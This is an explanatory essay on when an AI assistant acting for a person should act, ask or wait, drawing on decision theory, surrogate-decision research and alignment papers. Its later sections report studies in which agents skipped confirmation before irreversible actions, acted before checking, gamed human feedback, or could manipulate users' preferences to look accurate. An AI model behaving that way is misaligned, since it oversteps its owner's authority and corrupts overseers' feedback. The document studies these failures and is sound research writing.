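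People who agree about how good or bad every outcome is may still disagree about how much risk to take. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends a theory in which people on both sides of such a disagreement can be rational. In ordinary expected utility theory, a 30 per cent chance of a benefit counts for 30 per cent of the benefit's value. Buchak's theory lets people give it less weight, or more. In one of her examples, a person can keep a dull job worth 4 units or join a start-up whose expected value is 4.01. Someone who squares the probabilities, so that a 30 per cent chance counts for only 9 per cent, values the start-up at 3.10 and reasonably keeps the job.

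Squaring the probabilities also moves the threshold for treatment. If r(p) is the weight that a person gives to a chance p, doctors should treat when

T(1 − r(p)) ≤ W(1 − r(1 − p))

With a ratio of 9 to 1 and r(p) = p², the threshold falls from 10 to 5.7 per cent, so withholding now requires more than 94 per cent confidence. For the man who thinks wrongful treatment is four times as bad, it rises from 80 to 87 per cent. Caution makes each of them require more confidence before risking the error he fears more. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold stays at 50 per cent, and making both a hundred times worse still doesn't change it. Even a very cautious person of this kind has no reason to demand more accuracy just because the stakes are higher.

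Buchak's own question is how much risk to take for someone else. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but help a pulled muscle a little. You might gamble on heat for your own shoulder, but Buchak thinks you should give your acquaintance ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. She argues that you should follow the person's own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. A bad outcome needs a stronger justification than a good one, and the fact that the gamble might have gone well is a weak justification to offer someone in agony.

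She treats tastes differently. If you are buying ice cream for someone and don't know which flavour he likes, it makes sense to be swayed by what most people prefer. But learning that most people would take a risk shouldn't sway you if a sizeable minority wouldn't. This is a serious problem for the population-based predictor. If 70 per cent of people like the father would accept a dangerous operation, his doctors would still have to choose the safer course under the principle, unless they knew something about his own attitude to risk. That protects the cautious 30 per cent but denies the others an operation they would accept. It seems right when the cautious option does the others little harm, as with ice, but not when it deprives them of their only chance to recover.

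The principle also assumes that everyone knows which outcome is worst. In the shoulder case, it is obviously intense pain. With life support, one person's worst outcome is dying when he could have recovered, and another's is surviving for years in a state he dreaded. Erring on the side of caution would mean continuing life support for the first person and stopping it for the second, so the doctors need to learn about the father's values before they can tell which choice is cautious.

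Other philosophers dispute both halves of the principle. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) surveys their views. Bovens thinks that someone who chooses for another person may reasonably be more cautious than that person would be, even when that person's attitude to risk is known, because nobody wants to be responsible for a disaster. Many surrogates must feel this way, but this view comes close to letting the daughter's fear of blame decide her father's treatment. Hecht, by contrast, argues that a gamble on someone's behalf can be permissible if it gives that person a chance of a minimally decent life. This may apply to a patient who will otherwise remain in a very bad condition.

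According to the same survey, whether doctors must respect the father's attitude to risk may depend on what such attitudes are. If he values safety for its own sake, ignoring his caution is like ignoring any of his other values. If caution is just his habitual way of getting what he wants, overriding it may wrong him no more than picking the lettuce on the right for a shopper who always takes the one on the left. A cautious man might even prefer that someone acting for him be bolder than he is.

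*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* also reports a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu, which found little relation between what people predict others would choose and what they choose for them. A daughter who correctly predicts her father's answer may therefore still take a different risk for him than he would have taken. An AI system could be built to follow its own predictions consistently, but it would still need a threshold for how certain a prediction must be before it is acted on. Someone who sets up a personalised predictor could state in advance, for each kind of decision, how sure the doctors should be before they withhold treatment.

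## When should a system wait or ask instead of acting on its prediction?

A system should wait or ask when acting on a wrong guess would, on average, do more harm than the trouble of finding out what the person wants. It should usually wait if the action is irreversible, and act if a mistake is easy to fix. The option of asking also limits what we can learn about AI assistants from surrogates' accuracy. Researchers measure surrogates because some patients can no longer answer, but the owner of an AI assistant can usually reply to a message.

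### Why an irreversible action needs more evidence

An AI assistant is 70 per cent sure that its owner would want to sell her late mother's piano to a buyer who has just made a good offer. Selling is worth 10 units if she would want it and −20 if she wouldn't, and keeping the piano is worth 0. Selling now is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, slightly more than keeping the piano.

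The assistant could instead wait until she is out of a meeting and ask her. Suppose the delay reduces the expected value by 1, because the buyer might lose interest. The assistant then sells only if she agrees, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6, far more than selling now. But if the buyer would give the piano back for a small fee, a mistake loses only 2. Selling now is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, so the assistant should sell without asking.

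The prediction is equally accurate in both cases, but the assistant should be at least 95 per cent sure before acting without asking if the sale is final, and only 50 per cent sure if the buyer would return the piano.

Economists developed this reasoning for land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. A developer who waits can still build later, but can't turn a built-up valley back into wilderness. Preserving the land for now therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who also published in 1974.

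*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes quasi-option value from a related measure used in the study of investment. Quasi-option value is what the learning is worth to someone who has waited, while the investment measure is the net gain from waiting. In the piano example, learning the owner's answer is worth 6, because deciding with it is worth 7 and deciding without it is worth 1. The net gain from waiting is 5, after subtracting the loss from the delay.

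Waiting has no such value if the assistant learns nothing from it. If the assistant might fail to reach the owner and would then have to rely on its prediction, waiting is better than selling now only if the chance of reaching her is greater than one in six. Imperfect evidence can still be worth getting. If her sister is right about what she wants four times in five, asking the sister is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3.4, well above the value of selling now.

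### The error that a court could not correct

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990) is a legal example of this reasoning. Nancy Cruzan had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. The main evidence of her wishes was statements she had made to a housemate about a year before the crash, including that she would not want to live as a "vegetable". Missouri's highest court required clear and convincing evidence and held that her statements fell short. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state may set that standard.

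The majority reasoned that a standard of proof determines who bears the risk of a mistake. If doctors wrongly continue treatment, someone may still correct the error if medicine advances, the law changes or new evidence of the patient's wishes appears. Wrongly withdrawing treatment is "not susceptible of correction". The majority also doubted that relatives' views would necessarily match the patient's, which fits later research on surrogates.

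Justice Brennan, joined by two other dissenters, replied that for the patient "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable". Someone kept alive against her will loses what the right to refuse treatment is meant to protect. Her family suffers for longer, their memory of her becomes distorted, and stopping treatment later can't undo that harm. Brennan also thought new evidence was unlikely to emerge, and he objected that Missouri required no proof that Cruzan would have wanted the feeding to continue.

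Later in 1990, Cruzan's former colleagues came forward with new evidence, their memories of what she had said. A Missouri judge then allowed her parents to stop the feeding, and she died that December.

The majority was right that continuing treatment keeps both choices open, but it said little about what the patient loses by waiting. In the piano example, waiting is better than selling only while the loss from waiting is less than 6. For someone who dreaded living in a vegetative state, every month adds to that loss, and Cruzan had been in one for more than seven years. Irreversibility is a good reason to wait while people are still likely to learn something, but not to wait indefinitely.

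### Treatment for a trial period

Doctors can sometimes keep the decision to treat partly reversible by using a time-limited trial. They agree with the family to use a treatment, such as a ventilator, for a set period, often days or a few weeks. They also agree in advance which signs would count as improvement or decline. At the end of the period, they decide whether to continue.

A two-week trial would give the father's doctors a better prognosis and give his daughter time to read his letters and call his friends. Even if she found nothing, the prognosis might be enough to decide, because his wishes are easier to predict when the likely outcome is clear.

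A trial also raises the confidence that doctors need before they withhold treatment. Without a trial, if wrongly withholding treatment is nine times as bad as years of unwanted treatment, the threshold formula requires more than 90 per cent confidence that he would refuse. If a trial means an unwanted fortnight that is only a fifth as bad as those years, and the doctors will know his wishes by the end of it, the threshold rises to about 98 per cent. A prediction of refusal with 72 per cent confidence is well below both thresholds.

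All this depends on people being willing to stop treatment. Medical ethics generally treats stopping a ventilator as equivalent to never starting it, but many families and doctors find stopping much harder. A trial that was supposed to keep both options open can also close one of them. After a severe brain injury, a patient may begin to breathe unaided during the trial and then survive in a condition he dreaded. Withdrawing the ventilator would then no longer let him die.

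### When to hand a decision back

A system abstains when it asks, waits or hands the decision to someone else instead of acting on its prediction. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for abstaining in pattern recognition. For example, a machine that sorts post by reading addresses could pass an illegible envelope to a clerk.

As *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains the rule, a system should abstain when the expected cost of acting is higher than the cost of abstaining. If an error costs 1, asking costs c and the system is right with probability q, acting costs 1 − q on average. The system should therefore act only if

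q > 1 − c

If asking costs a tenth of an error, the system should act only above 90 per cent confidence.

The same rule can give an AI assistant very different thresholds for different tasks. Suppose its owner would pay £1 to avoid an interruption. If ordering the wrong lunch would cost her £5, the assistant should order without asking when it is more than 80 per cent sure. For a non-refundable £500 flight, it should be more than 99.8 per cent sure. If she can cancel the flight for free and would pay only £10 to avoid the trouble of a mistake, 90 per cent is enough.

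The table shows what happens as an invented system hands more cases back to the person. The system makes 1,000 predictions, 200 each at 95, 85, 70, 60 and 50 per cent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and hands back the least certain cases first. The person's answer is always correct, and the last two columns count each error as 1.

| Acted on | Handed back | Errors | Accuracy on cases acted on | Total cost if a question costs 0.1 | Total cost if a question costs 0.3 |
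|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 280 | 72% | 280 | 280 |
| 800 | 200 | 180 | 78% | 200 | 240 |
| 600 | 400 | 100 | 83% | 140 | 220 |
| 400 | 600 | 40 | 90% | 100 | 220 |
| 200 | 800 | 10 | 95% | 90 | 250 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | – | 100 | 300 |

Accuracy on the cases where the system acts rises from 72 to 95 per cent, although the system has no more information about anyone. An accuracy figure for a system that can abstain therefore means little without the share of cases in which it acts.

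If an error is ten times as bad as a question, the best policy is to act on only the 200 most certain predictions, which are 95 per cent accurate. The next 200 are 85 per cent accurate, so acting on all 400 would still give 90 per cent accuracy overall. But each prediction in the second group has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, and asking is better whenever that chance is above 10 per cent.

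Without good calibration, these gains shrink or disappear. If the system were right 72 per cent of the time whatever confidence it reported, the 200 cases it acted on would contain 56 errors instead of 10. A system that ranked its predictions correctly but was always overconfident would still become more accurate by handing cases back, though it would act on too many at a 90 per cent threshold. Not every confidence figure has to be exact, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the rule depends only on whether confidence is above 80 per cent, so reporting 88 per cent instead of 96 would not change the decision.

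*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested digital twins that answered survey questions for their owners only when they were more than 75 per cent confident. The twins answered 51.1 per cent of the questions and handed back the rest. Their answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, which the researchers considered highly accurate. But the twins were probably overconfident. If more than three-quarters of their answers had been exactly right, as their confidence implied, the others would have had to be off by almost four points on average, which is unlikely.

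Overconfidence would do the most harm on the questions that models predict worst. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, 2026) built AI versions of survey respondents from their earlier answers and tested them on later ones. The AI versions did worst on subjective questions, questions that divided people and rare answers. A system should leave those cases to the person, but it will do so only if it is also less confident about them.

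The usual way of scoring predictions discourages abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that if a mistake and an abstention both score zero, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Surrogate studies that count "don't know" as a miss create the same incentive, so an AI system trained to beat surrogates on such a test would learn never to ask.

### Whether language models recognise an uncertain preference

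On factual questions, language models abstain more when they are less confident. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a 0.1 increase in calibrated confidence made GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did.

Models seem to handle uncertainty about a user's preferences less well. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says she likes savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and then says she has come to enjoy sweet things. The researchers first asked people which replies they would prefer in 500 such dialogues. 90 per cent chose a reply that simply acted on the preference when it was settled, but only 8.5 per cent did when it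 had become uncertain. In the uncertain cases, most wanted the assistant to ask, check or offer alternatives.

Eight language models then wrote their own replies. The table shows how often they used an approach that people found acceptable, and how often they picked an acceptable reply when choosing from four. Random picking would have scored 50 per cent.

| State of the preference | Acceptable approach in the model's own reply | Acceptable reply picked from four |
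|---|---|---|
| Settled | 83% | 90% |
| Uncertain | 37% | 82% |
| Changed | 48% | 84% |

The models could usually recognise a suitable reply but often didn't write one. Their most common mistake was to keep acting on the old preference. Explaining to them when to use each approach didn't consistently help, though training aimed at the problem helped somewhat. Other language models wrote the dialogues and scored most of the replies, but human judges largely agreed with the scoring.

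*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when the available information doesn't determine an answer, models make hidden assumptions, such as completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. If a user had named only her favourite holiday destination, a model might rank Belgium above Portugal only because it comes first alphabetically. Explicitly letting the models say they were uncertain solved the problem in some settings but not others.

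### Whether agents ask before they act

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email, files and payments. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten models would ask before acting in 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs designed to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can either move a thumbnail image to the bin, where the user could restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently.

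When an action was made irreversible, the share of trials in which the models chose to act fell by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. The direction is encouraging, but the test used only 12 pairs, and some pairs differed in more than reversibility.

Every model asked for permission less often when it did the tasks with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5 per cent of its judgments but in only 4.2 per cent of the tasks. The two tests differed in several ways, so it isn't clear what caused the drop. Still, a developer who only asks a model whether it would check with the user may badly overestimate how often it will.

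Agents also sometimes check too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had one version that the agent should carry out and another that contained a reason to stop. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs, while acting at random would have scored at most 25 per cent. In one type of failure, an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook cancelled it before finding out that no suitable replacement existed. It could have looked for a replacement first without asking the user. Companies have released stronger models since, but Liu and colleagues found that being good at tasks had little to do with knowing when to stop.

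An agent can misread a person's wish not to be asked. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had simulated users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents kept notes for later sessions, and 93 per cent of the notes the researchers rated were broader than the original instruction. The researchers then gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks, some unrelated to coding, in which the agents should have checked before doing something irreversible.

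Without the notes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1 per cent of the time. With them, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 per cent of cases and Opus in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task. They even skipped checks they could have made without disturbing the user. Keeping the full conversation instead of a note usually made skipping less common but didn't eliminate it, so better note-taking alone won't solve the problem.

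### People who can answer for themselves

Surrogates' 68 per cent accuracy measures how well people guess someone's preferences when they can't ask. Outside such studies, people can often ask, as when a daughter calls her father to find out what he wants for his birthday.

If an assistant can reach its owner, the right benchmark for its prediction is the owner's own answer, not a relative's guess. People don't always answer consistently, but their answers are a much better guide than a guess that is wrong one time in three, and the owner has the authority to decide. An assistant that predicted as accurately as a spouse but never asked could easily serve its owner worse than a less accurate one that asked about the right things.

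A fairer human benchmark would let a spouse or personal assistant either predict or ask, and would count both errors and questions. The studies of surrogates and couples didn't score people this way. People might not do very well on such a benchmark, because the couples who predicted each other's tastes were so overconfident that they would probably have asked too rarely.

Some people can answer only later, or can make only some decisions themselves. An assistant's owner may be asleep when the last cheap seats are selling out, and someone with early dementia may be able to choose her supper but not decide about surgery. An assistant that can't wait for an answer can often take an easily reversed step, such as reserving a seat without paying or drafting an email without sending it. This serves the same purpose as a time-limited trial and is usually much less burdensome.

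Whether the assistant should ask or wait, and what it should ask, depends on what it doesn't know. *Vision* (2026), a proposal for assistants that act without being told to, suggests asking the user about a general preference when the assistant is relying mainly on what most people like. If it knows she usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun, it might ask only whether she is working at her screen now. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, it should wait for another reading, and if it can't tell who will be affected, it might hold off until it can. If it learns that the user has no stable preference, her answer today is weak evidence of what she will want tomorrow.

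Patients can also answer questions before they lose capacity. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people trained an AI proxy on five scenarios about CPR. Its decisions matched theirs 86.7 per cent of the time, which fits 65 of 75 decisions. The National University of Singapore reports the same figure for its P4 prototype, possibly from the same workshops, since some of the researchers work there. Among other roles, participants imagined a proxy whose decisions need human approval. If the patient is in a coma, someone else would have to give that approval, and would again be judging what the patient wanted.

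### The cost of too many questions

Chow's rule gives every question the same penalty, but the twentieth question of the day is more annoying than the first. In Dey and colleagues' study, fewer than one in 20 people wanted the assistant to ask or check when a preference was already settled. The models that Pochampally tested held back in 19 to 29 per cent of the cases where most human judges would have acted, and acted in 20 to 59 per cent of the cases where most would have held back. Asking more often in every case would therefore make the models hold back even more often when most judges would act.

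Asking too many questions can also make the answers less useful. In the table of 1,000 predictions, if a question counts as a tenth as bad as an error, the best policy is to ask 800 questions. But suppose the owner is so tired of them that she approves half without reading them. She would then approve about 135 wrong predictions, and the system would make another 10 errors without asking, for a total of 145. If the system asked only about the 400 least certain cases and she read every question, there would be 100 errors and half as many interruptions.

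Annoyed users may also tell the assistant to stop asking altogether. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, unnecessary questions about trivial chores led to this instruction, and the agents later applied it to decisions that mattered.

Owners can avoid many of these questions by setting rules in advance. An owner might tell her assistant to ask before it deletes anything permanently, spends more than £100 or writes to someone new. When Pochampally gave three models explicit written rules for when to act and when to ask, they made the right decision at least 97 per cent of the time, though mostly in simple, artificial cases. The assistant must also remember what each rule covers. An owner who doesn't want to be asked about old to-do files may still want to be asked about the piano.

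## Does the benchmark hold for AI systems that act on a person's values across many decisions?

A human proxy's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate an AI system must be when it searches thousands of options, serves millions of people or acts for one person for years. Accuracy that is enough for some of these tasks can be far too low for others. Researchers test human proxies on one yes-or-no question at a time, and a wrong prediction affects only the score. An assistant planning a user's holiday might compare thousands of combinations of flights and hotels and book the one it rates highest, so its errors affect what it books.

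### Picking the best of 100

Suppose an assistant compares 100 holidays for its owner. The holidays' true values to the owner are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The assistant's estimate for each holiday is its true value plus an error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, also with standard deviation 1.

The assistant ranks any two of these holidays correctly 75 per cent of the time. The best of the 100 is worth 2.51 on average, and the one the assistant picks is worth 1.77, about 71 per cent as much.

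The assistant expects its pick to be worth 3.55, twice its true value. A holiday can come top because it is good or because the assistant overrated it, and the winner is usually a bit of both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed errors. If all values are measured from the average,

expected true value = predicted value × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

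When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real.

In this model, the share of the best option's value that the owner gets depends only on P, the proportion of pairs the assistant ranks correctly. The share is sin(π(P − ½)), with the angle in radians. An assistant that ranks 68 per cent of pairs correctly gets her 54 per cent of the best holiday's value, and one that ranks 72 per cent correctly gets her 64 per cent. A lead of four percentage points, which was a weak reason to overrule the daughter of the man in a coma, here gives the owner nearly a fifth more value on every search.

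### When a few errors are huge

Now suppose the assistant also hugely overrates two holidays in every hundred, perhaps because it trusts fake reviews. The size of the error varies and is unrelated to how good the holiday is. The assistant still ranks 74 per cent of pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the difference.

| Holidays searched | Value of the best one | Value of the pick, ordinary errors only | Value of the pick, with gross errors too |
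|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

A wider search always helps if the assistant makes only ordinary errors, but if it also makes gross errors, a wider search helps at first and then does harm. Among 100 holidays, there is an 87 per cent chance that the assistant grossly overrates at least one, and an overrated holiday will then rank first. Among 1,000 this is practically certain, so the owner does no better than if she picked a holiday at random, and she does worse if holidays with fake reviews are worse than average.

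Gao and colleagues measured a similar effect in language models. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human opinions for the experiment would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and optimised answers to score well with the smaller models. As they optimised harder, the score from the large model first rose and then fell.

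Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because the gain would still grow even if they halved it. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extreme answers, unlike any the smaller models had learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model might keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra length had stopped helping.

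The true gain can fall slowly. When researchers generated n answers and picked the one with the highest predicted score, the true gain followed d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n and α and β depend on the reward model. If the gain peaked at 100 answers, it would fall to zero at about five million. Training a language model to score well can move it much further from its original answers than picking among them can. The experiment used models from 2022 and no human judges, so the exact curves may not apply to people's preferences.

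Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed mathematically in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome of optimising a predicted score depends heavily on how common huge errors are. If errors are light-tailed, meaning that huge ones are extremely rare, harder optimisation can keep raising the true value. If they are heavy-tailed, so that huge ones are less rare, a system can reach any predicted score without achieving more true value than it did before optimisation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives the examples of judging education by test scores and health by step counts.

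The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, which is encouraging. But heavy tails are common in real-world data, and the researchers warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

Newer work links how much optimisation is useful to how much evidence there is about what people want. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a larger model. The true gain grew roughly with the square root of either the amount of optimisation or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. Doubling the largest possible gain would therefore mean raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power. If one person's tastes followed the same pattern, an assistant that had learned from 100 of its owner's choices would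 need 100 million to double its largest possible gain, however many options it searched.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. So an assistant that knows its owner as well as her husband does might be safe if it also considers no wider a range of options than he would.

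Another way to limit the damage, without making the assistant more accurate, is to let the owner make the final choice. If the assistant shows her its five top-rated holidays out of 100, and she can tell which is best, she gets one worth about 2.3 instead of 1.77. With gross errors, she gets about 2.1 instead of 0.24, because the five usually include at least one good holiday that the assistant rated accurately enough. This works for holidays because most people can judge them fairly well from a description, but it would work less well for pension funds.

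### The same mistake a million times

If a million families each make one decision for a relative, and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting it wrong, they will make 100,000 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is 300, so the total will almost certainly be between 99,000 and 101,000.

An AI system that makes the same decisions with the same accuracy will also make 100,000 errors on average. But if its errors about any two people have a correlation of even 0.1, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 95,000. If the errors are perfectly correlated, there is a 10% chance that the system is wrong about everyone, and otherwise it is right about everyone.

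When each error harms only one person, it hardly matters whether the errors happen at the same time. If a million assistants order the wrong lunch on one day, the total harm is the same as if 100,000 did so on each of ten days. Other errors are much worse when they happen together. An assistant that withdraws its owner's savings from a bank because it misjudged what she wanted causes her some trouble, but if a million assistants do this on the same morning, the bank could fail.

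Families' errors aren't fully independent either, since surrogates often err towards too much treatment. But when relatives project their own wishes onto a patient, their mistakes vary from family to family because their wishes do.

An AI system is more likely than human proxies to have the same bias about everyone, partly because its developers train it on biased human judgements. The British government's AI Security Institute describes human judgement as critical at every stage of alignment training, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. It lists biased judgement, contested values and limited attention among the bottlenecks. Assistants from different companies may also share errors if the companies trained them on similar data.

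One advantage of a shared error is that it is hard to miss if a million users complain about it. But users have to recognise the error first, and they may not if each of the assistant's choices seems reasonable on its own.

### Small errors over many years

An assistant that shops for its owner might typically misjudge how much she wants to spend by £1 on each purchase. If it is equally likely to spend too much or too little, the errors partly cancel out. After 1,000 purchases, the total will typically be off by about £32, which is £1 times the square root of 1,000.

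If the assistant's bias towards more expensive products also adds 10 pence to each purchase, she will have overspent by another £100. This bias is only a tenth of the size of the random error, but their cumulative effects are equal after about 100 purchases. A researcher would need to check almost 800 purchases to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. For a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, a small consistent bias can matter more than a much larger random error, even though a test on single questions would rank the random error as worse.

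Even random errors don't always cancel out. If an assistant declines a party its owner would have enjoyed and accepts one that bores her, the second mistake doesn't make up for the first.

Each decision can also affect the evidence for the next. Suppose the assistant declines several invitations because its owner has been tired. Her friends invite her less often, and after a few months her diary looks like that of someone who prefers to stay at home. The diary then seems to support the assistant's original mistake. A surrogate who answers a questionnaire can't create evidence in this way.

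### Preferences that come to fit the predictions

An assistant that acts for someone every day can also change the preferences it is predicting, which surrogates in the accuracy studies had no chance to do. Suppose an assistant starts out right about 70 out of 100 of its owner's tastes. It acts on all its predictions, so she keeps getting the 30 things it is wrong about, and she gradually comes to like half of them. A year later, it is right about 85 of her tastes without having learned anything more about her.

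Training an assistant to predict a person's choices as accurately as possible rewards it just as much for making her easier to predict as for learning what she values. If influencing her in this way raises the assistant's score, training can favour it even if nobody designed the assistant to manipulate her.

Gao and colleagues expect that AI systems may one day be able to deliberately manipulate the measure that developers train them on. If that measure is a person's approval, the system would be manipulating the person. Gao and colleagues also cite a much simpler case from 2017, in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

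Not all influence is bad. Friends and partners change each other's tastes all the time, and an owner whose assistant introduces her to jazz may be grateful. To tell whether the assistant has learned her preferences or changed them, a developer could record them before it starts, then score its later predictions against both her old and new answers. If it improves only on the new ones, either it has influenced her or she has changed for some other reason. Comparing her with similar people who didn't use the assistant would help show which. The developer could also ask whether she is happy with the change, though the assistant may have influenced that answer too.

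### Whether human-level judgement of values is enough

AI alignment researchers disagree about whether the problem of specifying human values would be solved by a system that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) addressed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers had long warned that human values are too complex for anyone to write down as a goal for a machine. In one essay, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone who wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out of it.

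Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving this problem. When people asked it which outcomes were good and which were bad, it answered nearly as well as an average person, in words that anyone could check. He expected that developers would soon be able to use such a model as a "human value function", which takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgement of it. He considered a solution adequate if it was "about as good as humans". He thought a much higher standard was unreasonable, partly because he read Yudkowsky's essay as being about an ordinary person's judgements.

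He did not claim that this would make powerful AI safe, since developers would still need to make a system care about the value function. A year later, he restated his main point in terms of behaviour. He said that language models usually do what their users mean, whereas people had feared that an AI system would follow a flawed instruction to a disastrous extreme.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to have difficulty predicting what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is giving the system the right preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder. In his view, even perfect predictions of human judgements would not make a system act on them. He also doesn't think it would be sane to put a language model's predictions of what people say about morality in charge of a superintelligence.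 He would rather give it goals such as having little impact on the world. Another commenter objected that language models have also learned about goals like these, because people write about them.

Vojta Kovarik, one of Barnett's critics, accepts that current language models care about people's preferences, but doubts this would hold for much more powerful systems. He thinks they might also care about other things, pursue approval instead of what people want, or fail under much stronger optimisation.

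One reply compared GPT-4 to a telephone. A developer could already build a machine that dials a random number and asks whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks this would solve alignment. A defender of Barnett's position answered that a stranger on the phone would be slow and know almost nothing about the decision, while a language model inside the system could follow the system's reasoning and judge every step. This is a real advantage, but it comes from the model being available and well informed rather than more accurate than a person.

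The holiday example suggests that both sides could be partly right. A judge that ranks 74 per cent of pairs correctly can give useful advice on one question at a time, and most of Barnett's evidence came from such questions. If a powerful system used the same judge to search a thousand plans, the result could be worthless. Ordinary people might judge no better, because they have never had to rank the strangest of a billion plans. Matching them on everyday questions therefore isn't evidence that a system is safe under extreme optimisation. Whether it fails depends on how often the judge makes gross errors and how widely the system searches.

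The two sides also mean somewhat different things by human values. Barnett means judgements that ordinary people make now. Yudkowsky has proposed a more ambitious target called coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Barnett treats this as something to hope for, but not as necessary to avoid human extinction. The bioethicists disagreed in a similar way about whether to predict a patient's choices or his underlying values.

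Later writers still disagree. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) claims that people can now convey what they want to a computer, which they could not do ten years ago. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) puts outer alignment, roughly the task of finding a good goal for a system, first among the reasons alignment might be hard.

Others think the target can be more modest. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, rejects the idea that developers should focus on giving AI systems values that would be safe to optimise without limit. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, wants a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. Researchers could understand its work because it would be in their own field. Leike's standard therefore requires human checking as well as parity with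 human skill.

### Why imperfect helpers usually work out

People often hand decisions to helpers who know them imperfectly. A personal assistant books flights, an estate agent picks houses to view, and a husband buys the food even though couples often misjudge each other's tastes. These arrangements usually work well enough because the person can see the results, complain and take the job back. The best argument for the human benchmark is that a helper can be useful without being highly accurate.

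However, these helpers are safe partly for reasons unrelated to how well they know the person they're helping. The husband considers perhaps a dozen holidays, makes mistakes that other helpers don't all repeat, and tells his wife what he has booked. An AI system with the same accuracy won't have those limits unless its developers build them in.

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, specifies more exactly when correction is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system must also be unable to corrupt its training or seize resources before people can respond.

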